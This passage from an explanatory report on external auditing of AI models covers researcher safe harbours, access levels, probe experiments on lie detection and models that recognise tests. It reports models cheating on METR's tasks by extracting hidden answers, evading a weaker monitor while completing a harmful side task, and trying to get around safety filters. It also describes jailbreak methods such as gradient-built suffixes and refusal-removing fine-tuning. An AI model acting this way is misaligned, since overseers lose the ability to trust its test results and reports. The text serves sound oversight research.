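Their remedy is a safe harbour in two parts. In the legal part, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. These rules typically require researchers to avoid harming users, promptly report what they find, and keep the details confidential for a set time, usually 90 days. In the technical part, the developer promises to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and, if it does suspend them, to offer a transparent appeal and restore access. A developer could also let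 universities or nonprofits decide which researchers deserve access. Neither part protects researchers from criminal prosecution, which matters for tests of image generators because producing some kinds of image is a crime whatever the reason.

The proposal depends heavily on who decides what good faith means. When it appeared in March 2024, several developers already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into somebody else's account. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed them had little protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. Developers can rewrite these terms at any time, so an auditor needs to read the current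 version before each test.

### Invented teenagers on ChatGPT

Test accounts work well on chatbots when they suit the question. For *Fake friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one each for mental health, eating disorders and drugs. Its researchers used a fixed list of 20 prompts for each child and recorded conversations of up to two hours. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's consent if they are under 18, but the Center found that ChatGPT didn't check age or consent.

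The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT took two minutes to advise one of the children on how to cut herself "safely". When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could often get an answer by saying it was for a friend or a school presentation, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU site about children's online safety. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then provided detailed, personal plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

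The Center also repeated its questions on a larger scale and collected 1,200 responses. It classed 638 (53%) as harmful. Education Week (2025) reports that 47% of the harmful responses, about 300, included a follow-up that encouraged more harmful behaviour. OpenAI replied on August 5, 2025 that it was still working to improve how the chatbot identified sensitive situations, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*.

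The Center used invented users, as Datta and colleagues did, but all three were 13, so the test can't show whether ChatGPT treated children differently from adults. It didn't need an adult comparison group, because if a chatbot shouldn't tell a 13-year-old how to hide an eating disorder, one clear example is enough to show a failure. Responsibility is also easier to assign than it was with Google's ads, since OpenAI built both the model and its safeguards. But an outsider still can't tell whether the model or a safeguard failed. Longpre and colleagues point out that even a refusal could come from the model, a separate filter or the website.

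The 53% is the share of answers the Center judged harmful when it asked questions chosen for being risky. It doesn't measure how often teenagers' conversations go wrong. Comparing results over time is even harder. Better Internet for Kids says that when the Center put the same questions to GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as safer, the harmful share rose from 43% to 53%. But the Center's first report had already given a figure of 53%, so the 43% must come from some other baseline. Without knowing that baseline, a reader can't tell whether GPT-5 was worse than its predecessor. To find out, an auditor would have to give both models identical prompts, many times each, and have people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

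### What test accounts can't reach

An auditor with a test account can examine only what the developer has released, which rules out both GPT-6.1 Astra and the main model in the Hugging Face breach. The public already has access to a new model by the time auditors can use test accounts to find a danger in it.

Released models also come with their safeguards on. If a chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon, its developer's filters may be working, or the model may lack the information to help. The difference matters because someone may later get around the filters or steal the model. To tell which is the case, an evaluator usually needs a version without the refusals, which only the developer can supply. A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

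Auditors can also be suspended for what they ask. A researcher who asks how to make a pathogen looks just like a customer who wants to make one, and the public would roughly want the developer to suspend both. The risk of suspension grows with the size of the test. A search for very rare behaviour can take hundreds of thousands of questions about pathogens, and most accounts would be suspended before asking that many. Spreading the questions over many accounts makes the auditor look more like an organised criminal group.

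A safe harbour helps only partly here. Under the legal version, a court or the company judges the researcher's conduct afterwards. That is enough when the worst result is an offensive paragraph, but not when the model might produce working instructions for a weapon. For those requests, somebody has to approve the researcher beforehand. Longpre and colleagues would give that job to universities and nonprofits so that the developer can't simply pick its friends, but they acknowledge that the developer could still choose which of these institutions to work with and leave out its critics.

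## How much access an audit needs

After a developer approves an outside evaluator, the two still have to agree on what the evaluator may see. Evaluators usually ask for more than developers offer. In 2024 researchers argued about this mostly in general terms, but by the end of 2026 an experiment had measured the value of access in three kinds of audit.

### What an auditor can see

The least an auditor can work with is a model's outputs. She sends a question and reads the answer, as any customer does.

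A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. An auditor who can see these probabilities learns more from each question. Suppose a model would pick a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 tries. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one, while an auditor who sees the probabilities can see its probability of 0.001 on the first try.

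The model computes the probabilities in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list. These lists are the model's activations, and they depend on the input, while the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, are the same for every input. An auditor who has the weights can also compute gradients, which show how the output would change if she slightly changed any number in the calculation. She can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples she chooses.

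Auditors can also be given access to things outside the model: the training data, documents about how the developer built and tested the model, and staff who can explain them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access. It also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model's internals but can't copy the weights.

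An auditor can have a lot of one of these kinds of access and little of another. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent six days in OpenAI's offices but, as Goyal and colleagues point out, could not query the main model involved. In that respect, they had less access than an ordinary customer has to a released model.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator gets. They combine the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

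| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and raw reasoning, a version without training to refuse, a switch for the safety filters | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the filters' responses | Tool settings, methods of the internal tests | At least 20 business days |
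| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets, the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, though it goes well beyond what a customer gets. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

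Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. They read AL1 as the minimum. Yet the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about a week, too little time to meet that minimum. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They thought developers could already offer AL2 without much risk.

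The labels are imprecise. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as coming with "minimal information", but it requires details of safeguards, which they elsewhere class as "substantial". They describe AL2 as coming with substantial information, but it adds nothing about the training data. An evaluator will therefore tell readers more by listing what she had access to than by writing "AL2".

### The case against black-box audits

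Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access. In outline, it runs:

1. An auditor who sees only outputs can try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she will miss failures that she didn't think to look for.
2. With gradients, activations and fine-tuning, she can search for failures directly and find some that ordinary questions would not reveal.
3. With the developer's data and documents, she can choose better tests and trace a failure to the decision that caused it.
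4. Developers can give this access without much more risk of leaks than they already accept from their own employees.
5. So when an audit has to give strong assurance, the auditor should have more than black-box access.

The first premise is easy to accept for frontier models. Somebody could train a model to have what researchers call a backdoor, so that it misbehaves whenever it reads a particular phrase. If the phrase has five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 possibilities, and an auditor can only guess among them.

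In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access, but only as the minimum for an informative audit. They argue that it gives an auditor concrete evidence about the system, works for any type of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces results that are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails for a model that may recognise a test, because it could behave differently when it does.

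The strongest evidence for the second premise comes from attacks on the model. The auditor takes a request that the model refuses and adds a string of random words. She uses the gradient to find which replacement words would most raise the chance of an answer, swaps some in, and repeats the process until the model complies. The final string is usually gibberish, so a person typing questions would hardly ever find it. But Casper and colleagues also report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had built them on an open model and then tried them on the closed one. An auditor without access to a model's internals can therefore get some of the benefit of that access by working on a model whose internals are public.

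A safety evaluator can't adopt fine-tuning from bias audits in the same way. Researchers have fine-tuned a model on a small number of harmful examples and almost entirely undone its training to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator who does the same learns roughly what someone who stole the model's weights could get it to do.

Casper and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that an auditor can use a model's internals to show that a failure is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can at most report that she found no pandering in the examples she collected. If she also found that a user's politics couldn't be inferred from the model's activations, she could conclude that the model has no basis for political pandering. The logic is sound, but a capable language model would almost certainly register a user's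 politics in following the conversation, so the auditor would rarely get this result. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect.

The third premise is well supported outside frontier AI. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Documents also help an auditor work out who is responsible, which Datta and colleagues could not do for Google's job ads.

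Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that some models recognise tests without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so evaluators need access to the models' activations to notice. In one project with OpenAI, Apollo also had to edit a model's reasoning partway through, which customers can't do. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers use, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but the rule is practical, because the developer has already built the tools and can't easily claim they are useless when its own testers use them.

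Four months later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) asked for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its main reason was that outsiders usually tested the finished model shortly before release, while the trouble that led to the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside organisations don't go that far.

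### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers object most to the fourth premise, and some of their worries are well founded. Researchers have worked out design details of closed models using only the probabilities the models returned. Casper and colleagues concede that keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't fully protect them, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some combinations of weights and activations. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having somebody else decide.

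An evaluator who works for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees are probably a bigger risk, since developers regularly hire each other's researchers. They may well be right, but developers accept that risk because they need employees to build models, and they don't need evaluators for that.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that some other method, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always verify an AI system's performance better than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code itself, and Sandvig and colleagues had made much the same one in 2014. But auditors run experiments on a model's weights and activations rather than reading them like code.

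The security objection is about misuse. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of ways past the safety filters would help criminals. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- The developer keeps the model on its own servers and runs the auditor's analyses there. The auditor could first develop them on a mock model to which she has full access.
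- The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites.
- Contracts and laws punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors in the United States.

None of these is ready to use. Casper and colleagues say that building a remote system flexible enough for auditors and secure enough for developers is still a research problem, and they doubt that contracts alone would bind visiting auditors as tightly as a company binds its staff. Charnock and colleagues add that someone at the developer has to set up and supervise all this, and the people who know how may not have time. They suggest appointing a dedicated liaison, as other industries do.

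Privacy is harder to protect with these measures. Training data and records of conversations can both contain personal information, and a user who told a chatbot about an illness may mind an auditor reading that conversation even if the auditor never repeats it. Some newer techniques let an auditor run a calculation on data without seeing it, but Charnock and colleagues think most need to become more efficient before anyone relies on them for large models.

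Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also restrict access because a closer look could expose weaknesses that embarrass them or make them legally liable. An outsider can't easily distinguish this motive from an honest concern about secrets. But a developer worried mainly about secrets should want to know which audits don't need access to its model's internals.

### Measuring what access is worth

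In a November 2026 experiment, Goyal and colleagues tried to find out how much access an audit needs. They used small neural networks, which they call probes, in place of auditors. Each probe received what an auditor could see and produced a finding. The researchers trained each probe on cases where they knew the right answer, then scored it on cases outside its training data.

The experiment varied three resources: access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's final answer, to its raw score or probabilities, to its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or conversations the probe could use, and compute was the size of the probe, from about 500 adjustable numbers to 200,000. Every combination was run 64 times with different random choices. If two combinations scored the same, an auditor could substitute one for the other, for example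 by asking more questions when the developer refuses to show a hidden layer.

### Fairness gaps

For the fairness audit, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. Each classifier took five numbers about a person, one of which showed which of two groups the person belonged to, and output yes or no. The probe had to estimate the gap between the two groups' rates of "yes". If a classifier outputs yes for 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15, and a probe that estimates it at 0.12 is off by 0.03.

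More hidden layers cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and going from 4 queries to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large.

An auditor can measure a fairness gap from a model's outputs alone, because the gap is the difference between the model's average answers for two groups, however it reached those answers. If she queries the model about 50 people from each group, her estimate of a 0.15 gap has a standard error of about 0.10. With 5,000 people from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.01. A vendor that resists handing over its hiring tool's internals for this kind of audit therefore has a fairly strong case, as long as the auditor can ask enough questions and the answers are genuine.

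### Swapped answers

For the next audit, Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and acted as a dishonest developer. When the auditor asked about one person, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a similar person who had received the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

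With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Either answer is a plausible reply to any question, so an auditor who doesn't know the model has nothing to compare the answer with. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model.

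Those gains add up to an average of roughly 0.69, so even with every hidden layer the typical probe would flag the wrong response in about three pairs out of ten. The average includes probes given only a single query per model, and those given more did better. The auditor also depends on the developer for the activations, which a dishonest developer could fake, though Goyal and colleagues note that faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer. If the auditor had the weights, she could run the model herself and compare the results. She would then only have to check that customers use the same weights, perhaps by comparing some answers through an ordinary test account.

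### Lies

The last audit comes closest to what frontier evaluators do. Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights, from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), each with 24 to 72 billion weights. A user asked a model whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

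| Conversations used in training the probe | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer, the closest to the output, helped slightly more than thirty times as much data. Nearly all the benefit of seeing hidden layers came from that one, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times as large gained at most 0.035. This suggests that a developer worried about secrets might be able to give an evaluator most of what she needs by sharing only a small part of the model.

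But results varied by model. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and more data could replace the missing layers. An access rule that suits one model could easily be wrong for another.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to black-box auditors. The probe received the text only as a compressed count of its words. An auditor who read the statements could look them up, and she would catch every lie in this setting because each is a wrong answer to a checkable question. Goyal and colleagues say that other methods might do better with the same resources. Access to hidden layers should help more when the auditor can't look up the truth, as when she asks a model what it intends to do.

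The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With all the data and all the layers, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. In one unfamiliar kind, a model denied knowing something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. In a third, it picked a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on this third kind, no better than guessing. A frontier model that deliberately failed a test of dangerous knowledge would be doing something quite similar.

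More data and access sometimes made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. When they could see hidden layers, their scores tended to fall beyond about 560 conversations, and for the third kind of lie, seeing hidden layers did more harm than good. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which is missing when a model lies for some other reason. For Llama, scores dropped least on false self-descriptions, where the model may also have been told to lie.

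There are other reasons not to apply the exact figures to frontier models. Two of the three audits used classifiers with five inputs, and the third used open models much weaker than the best closed ones. Goyal and colleagues compare resources using contour charts that show the best of 64 runs, picked by its score on the test cases, which overstates how well the probes perform. The researchers also knew which replies were lies because they had arranged for the models to lie, but an evaluator at a frontier developer would not know this.

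### A search for a hidden objective

The probes tested for something known in advance, but an evaluator may have to identify a model's objective without knowing what it will look like. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had teams of auditors search a language model for a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not.

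This supports Casper and colleagues, since the task resembles a real investigation more than sorting replies into two groups does. But the successful team had access to both the model's weights and its training data, and it might have found the objective from the data alone. In that case, a developer could meet the need by sharing the data while keeping the weights private. With so few teams, luck and skill could also explain some of the difference.

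Charnock and colleagues say that one kind of access generally can't replace another, and give the example of a backdoor, which is very hard to find from outputs even with the full training data. But they also suggest that a developer in a hurry could partly make up for a short test by showing probabilities, which reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. The results from Goyal and colleagues suggest that both can be true. More data can make up for less access when the answer is already in the outputs, but much less so when someone has removed it.

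### Access is not evidence

By September 2026 leading AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make the results of evaluations useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure that results show much about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said in the same report that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to systems of many interacting ones.

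Even with deeper access, an audit can report something true but misleading. An evaluator could truthfully say that she had examined every layer of a model with a lie detector that scored 0.99, and had found no lies. But if she had trained the detector on one kind of lie and the model told another, the detector might have done no better than chance. Casper and colleagues say that auditors must disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results. Auditors who use a lie detector should also disclose how well it did on kinds of lie that weren't in its training data.

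## Systems and companies that behave differently under test

What an auditor observes may not resemble what happens when she isn't there, though auditors usually assume it does. A company can show her something other than what its customers get, which bias auditors have worried about for years. Unlike a hiring score, an AI model can also detect a test and behave differently, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

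### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars ran their full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Nearly half a million cars had the software, according to Yacobucci (2015), *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*.

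The instruments worked, but the test failed because it followed a fixed procedure that the software could detect. Repeating it would have given the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by measuring exhaust on the open road. A week after the violation notice, the EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for such software. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency would no longer rely on laboratory tests alone.

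Software detected the test, but people at Volkswagen had installed it, so the company was deceiving its auditor. Investigators could search for the code, question the engineers and punish the company.

### Fairwashing

A company with an unfair algorithm may be able to hide the unfairness by changing only its explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that prefers to lend to one demographic group. A rejected applicant might have got the loan if she had belonged to that group, or if her income were twice as high, and the bank tells her only about the income.

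In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice and showed that a company could automate it. They trained a complex model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness as the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much, and the model's gap was 0.13. Their program, LaundryML, searched for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agreed with the model but had a smaller gap. A dishonest company could show an auditor one of these lists and claim that it described the model.

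LaundryML gives each list a penalty and looks for low ones:

penalty = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × gap + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different answers. The company chooses β, the weight on looking fair, and λ, the weight on keeping the list short. Suppose one list disagrees with the model on 5% of people and has a gap of 0.13, while an equally long one disagrees on 9% and has a gap of 0.06. The scores below leave out the length penalty, which is the same for both, and the lower score wins. When β is 0.2, the first list, which is more faithful to the model, wins with a score of 0.066 against 0.084. When β is 0.7, the second list, which looks fairer, wins with 0.069 against 0.106.

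The best list for the census model matched the model's predictions for 90.8% of people and had a gap of only 0.058. For a model that predicted reoffending in Florida, the best list cut the racial gap from 0.17 to 0.080 but matched the model's predictions for only 74.8% of people. Aïvodji and colleagues also ran an existing auditing tool that ranks traits by how much they affect a model's predictions. The tool ranked gender second for the census model but last for the list that supposedly explained that model.

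If a company explains its model with a list that is wrong about 9% of the time, an auditor who can see 50 real decisions has a 99% chance of finding at least one mismatch. But any honest simplification of a complex model also gets some cases wrong, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the company chose the list to deceive her. She would do better to ignore the explanation and compute the gap from the decisions.

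If the company answers her queries with the rule list instead of the model, she has much less evidence of the substitution. As with the swapped answers in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, either the model's answer or the rule list's is plausible for any one person. The rule list's answers are also consistent with each other, because they all come from the same list. She would correctly measure the rule list's gap as 0.058, but no customer ever uses that system.

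In 2019 the false explanations fitted new people slightly less well than the people they were made for, which gave auditors some hope of detecting them. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) then found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations could also work for new people and even for other models, and concluded that they would be difficult to detect in practice. An auditor's best protection is to get some answers as an ordinary customer, since a company can't prepare special answers for an auditor it can't identify.

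### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting differently because of it are separate, and evaluators have measured the first two better than the change in behaviour.

Mentions of being tested are the easiest to count, because an evaluator can read the model's written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. It also reports that Anthropic saw the rate of such remarks rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

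But mentions can fall while recognition improves. The UK's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research, and compared it with two older models. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card:

| Model | Mentioned a test | Picked the test out of two conversations | Recognised a single conversation as a test |
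|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests, but an auditor who counted only mentions would have judged it the least aware. The middle column is the most useful because guessing would score 50%. The last column is hard to interpret without knowing how often each model mistook a real conversation for a test.

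Apollo Research had early versions of Opus 4.6 that same January and, unlike the Institute, observed high levels of stated awareness. The two groups used different tests, which may explain much of the difference. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary testing, but it decided that it couldn't learn much about the model from these results without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. This was a good decision, and harder than it sounds, because the developer was waiting for an answer and Apollo could have reported a clean result.

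Li and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests by asking them directly. They showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A randomly chosen test record scored higher than a randomly chosen record of real use between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6 did best. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

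These scores depend on the conversations used as well as the models' ability. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's conversations, about 11% of the variation in scores was due to which model had written the conversation. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. An evaluator could therefore change the ranking of models by choosing different conversations for comparison. Li and colleagues also assume that models answer the questions honestly, and they didn't test whether a model that can recognise a test when asked also does so unprompted.

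A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic found no explicit case of this in Opus 4.6 but concedes that its check could miss a subtle one.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

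GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same standard setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests would check. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

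| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. For comparison, METR had estimated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide but still usable range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

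Each way of counting cheating measures something slightly different. Counting it as failure suits an employer who wants to know what work the model can do properly, but it could understate the danger, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task. Counting it as success credits the model with programming it didn't do, although finding hidden answers is a skill that matters in computer security. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

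Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards at 50 hours. Under METR's usual rule, the whole interval is below that limit, but both other estimates are above it, so the choice of scoring rule would decide the audit's outcome. An auditor should therefore choose the rule before the test and, as METR did, also publish the results under the other rules.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. That conclusion may well be right, but the outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's own figures to reach it.

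METR also found the open cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour and the company had shared it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A smaller gap in a bias audit is good news as long as the data are genuine, but even a genuine improvement in test results is ambiguous when the model can recognise tests.

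### Hiding the audit

Housing testers and sock puppets work because the target doesn't know about the audit. A landlord who knew which applicants were testers could treat the paired testers equally and keep discriminating against other applicants. A tester only has to pass as an ordinary applicant for one visit, which isn't very hard.

An evaluator of a frontier model has to hide the test from both the company and the model. If the model has been released, she can often hide the test from the company by using an ordinary account, at least until her questions get the account suspended. Hiding it from the model is harder because the test is the model's input. Some tests are easy to make realistic, such as a teenager's question about dieting. But to test whether a model would sabotage its employer, an evaluator has to invent a workplace with files, colleagues and a convenient opportunity to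 do harm, and real workplaces seldom look like that.

Published tests are also hard to reuse because models may recognize them. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in the format of a well-known 2024 experiment that featured a fictional company, Jones Foods. The model's answer didn't mention the company, but its internal activations suggested that it had linked the prompt to the experiment. Models may also refuse to help make tests more realistic. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write code that would make test prompts look like real use, the model refused, partly on the grounds that this was deceptive.

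So hiding a test still works for checking the company, but much less well for checking the model. Evaluators have tried several substitutes.

One way to make a test resemble real use is to replay requests that people really made. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 9,000 random past requests from its employees' coding work, and its checks flagged no sabotage. Even if those checks would catch every case, zero in 9,000 is compatible with a true rate of about one in 3,000. Ordinary coding requests also give a model few chances to do something terrible, so replaying them reveals least about the rare situations that an auditor most wants to know about.

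Old conversations also keep traces of the model that wrote them. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tried this and then replaced more of the conversation, up to the last nine messages. Which model had written the original conversation still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how much the result looked like a test. Outside auditors also get only the records that the developer chooses, as with the dataset that Facebook offered.

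Evaluators can also look inside the model. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and recorded the difference in the model's activations. Anthropic then suppressed that difference while the model took its usual tests. The method resembles the use of paired testers in bias audits, except that the prompts in each pair differ in whether they indicate a test.

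Anthropic tried four versions of the difference, plus random ones for comparison. Suppressing one of the four made the model cooperate moderately more with misuse and harmful instructions, though it still misbehaved less than an unaltered Sonnet 4.5. The others had much smaller effects. In tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes, misbehaviour stayed near zero throughout.

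This is less reassuring because the suppression didn't fully work. It nearly eliminated mentions of testing in the blackmail scenario, but a tool that translates activations into words still found signs of awareness in many of the runs. The tool sampled 50 points in each run and counted the run if any suggested awareness, so its count may be too high. Anthropic couldn't suppress the difference much more strongly without making the model's output degenerate. It also points out that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, suppressing the suspicion damages a safeguard the model would have in real use, and the extra misbehaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

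The remaining substitute is to monitor the model at work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own. Monitoring real work avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but the model can do real damage. A rate just under 0.01% could still mean nearly 1,000 incidents in ten million outputs.

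A monitor can also miss things. In one test, Anthropic instructed Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task alongside its main job while a weaker model monitored its actions and reasoning. Opus 4.6 completed the side task without being flagged 18% of the time, more often than earlier models in the same setting. Monitoring after release has the same weakness, and by then many more people depend on it.

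These methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 drew on simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring of trial use and outside testing, according to a review by METR (2026). The company found no evidence of dangerous goals, but for that to be reassuring, it also had to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and developers need a reliable measure of a model's abilities to know when it no longer holds.

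## What counts as passing

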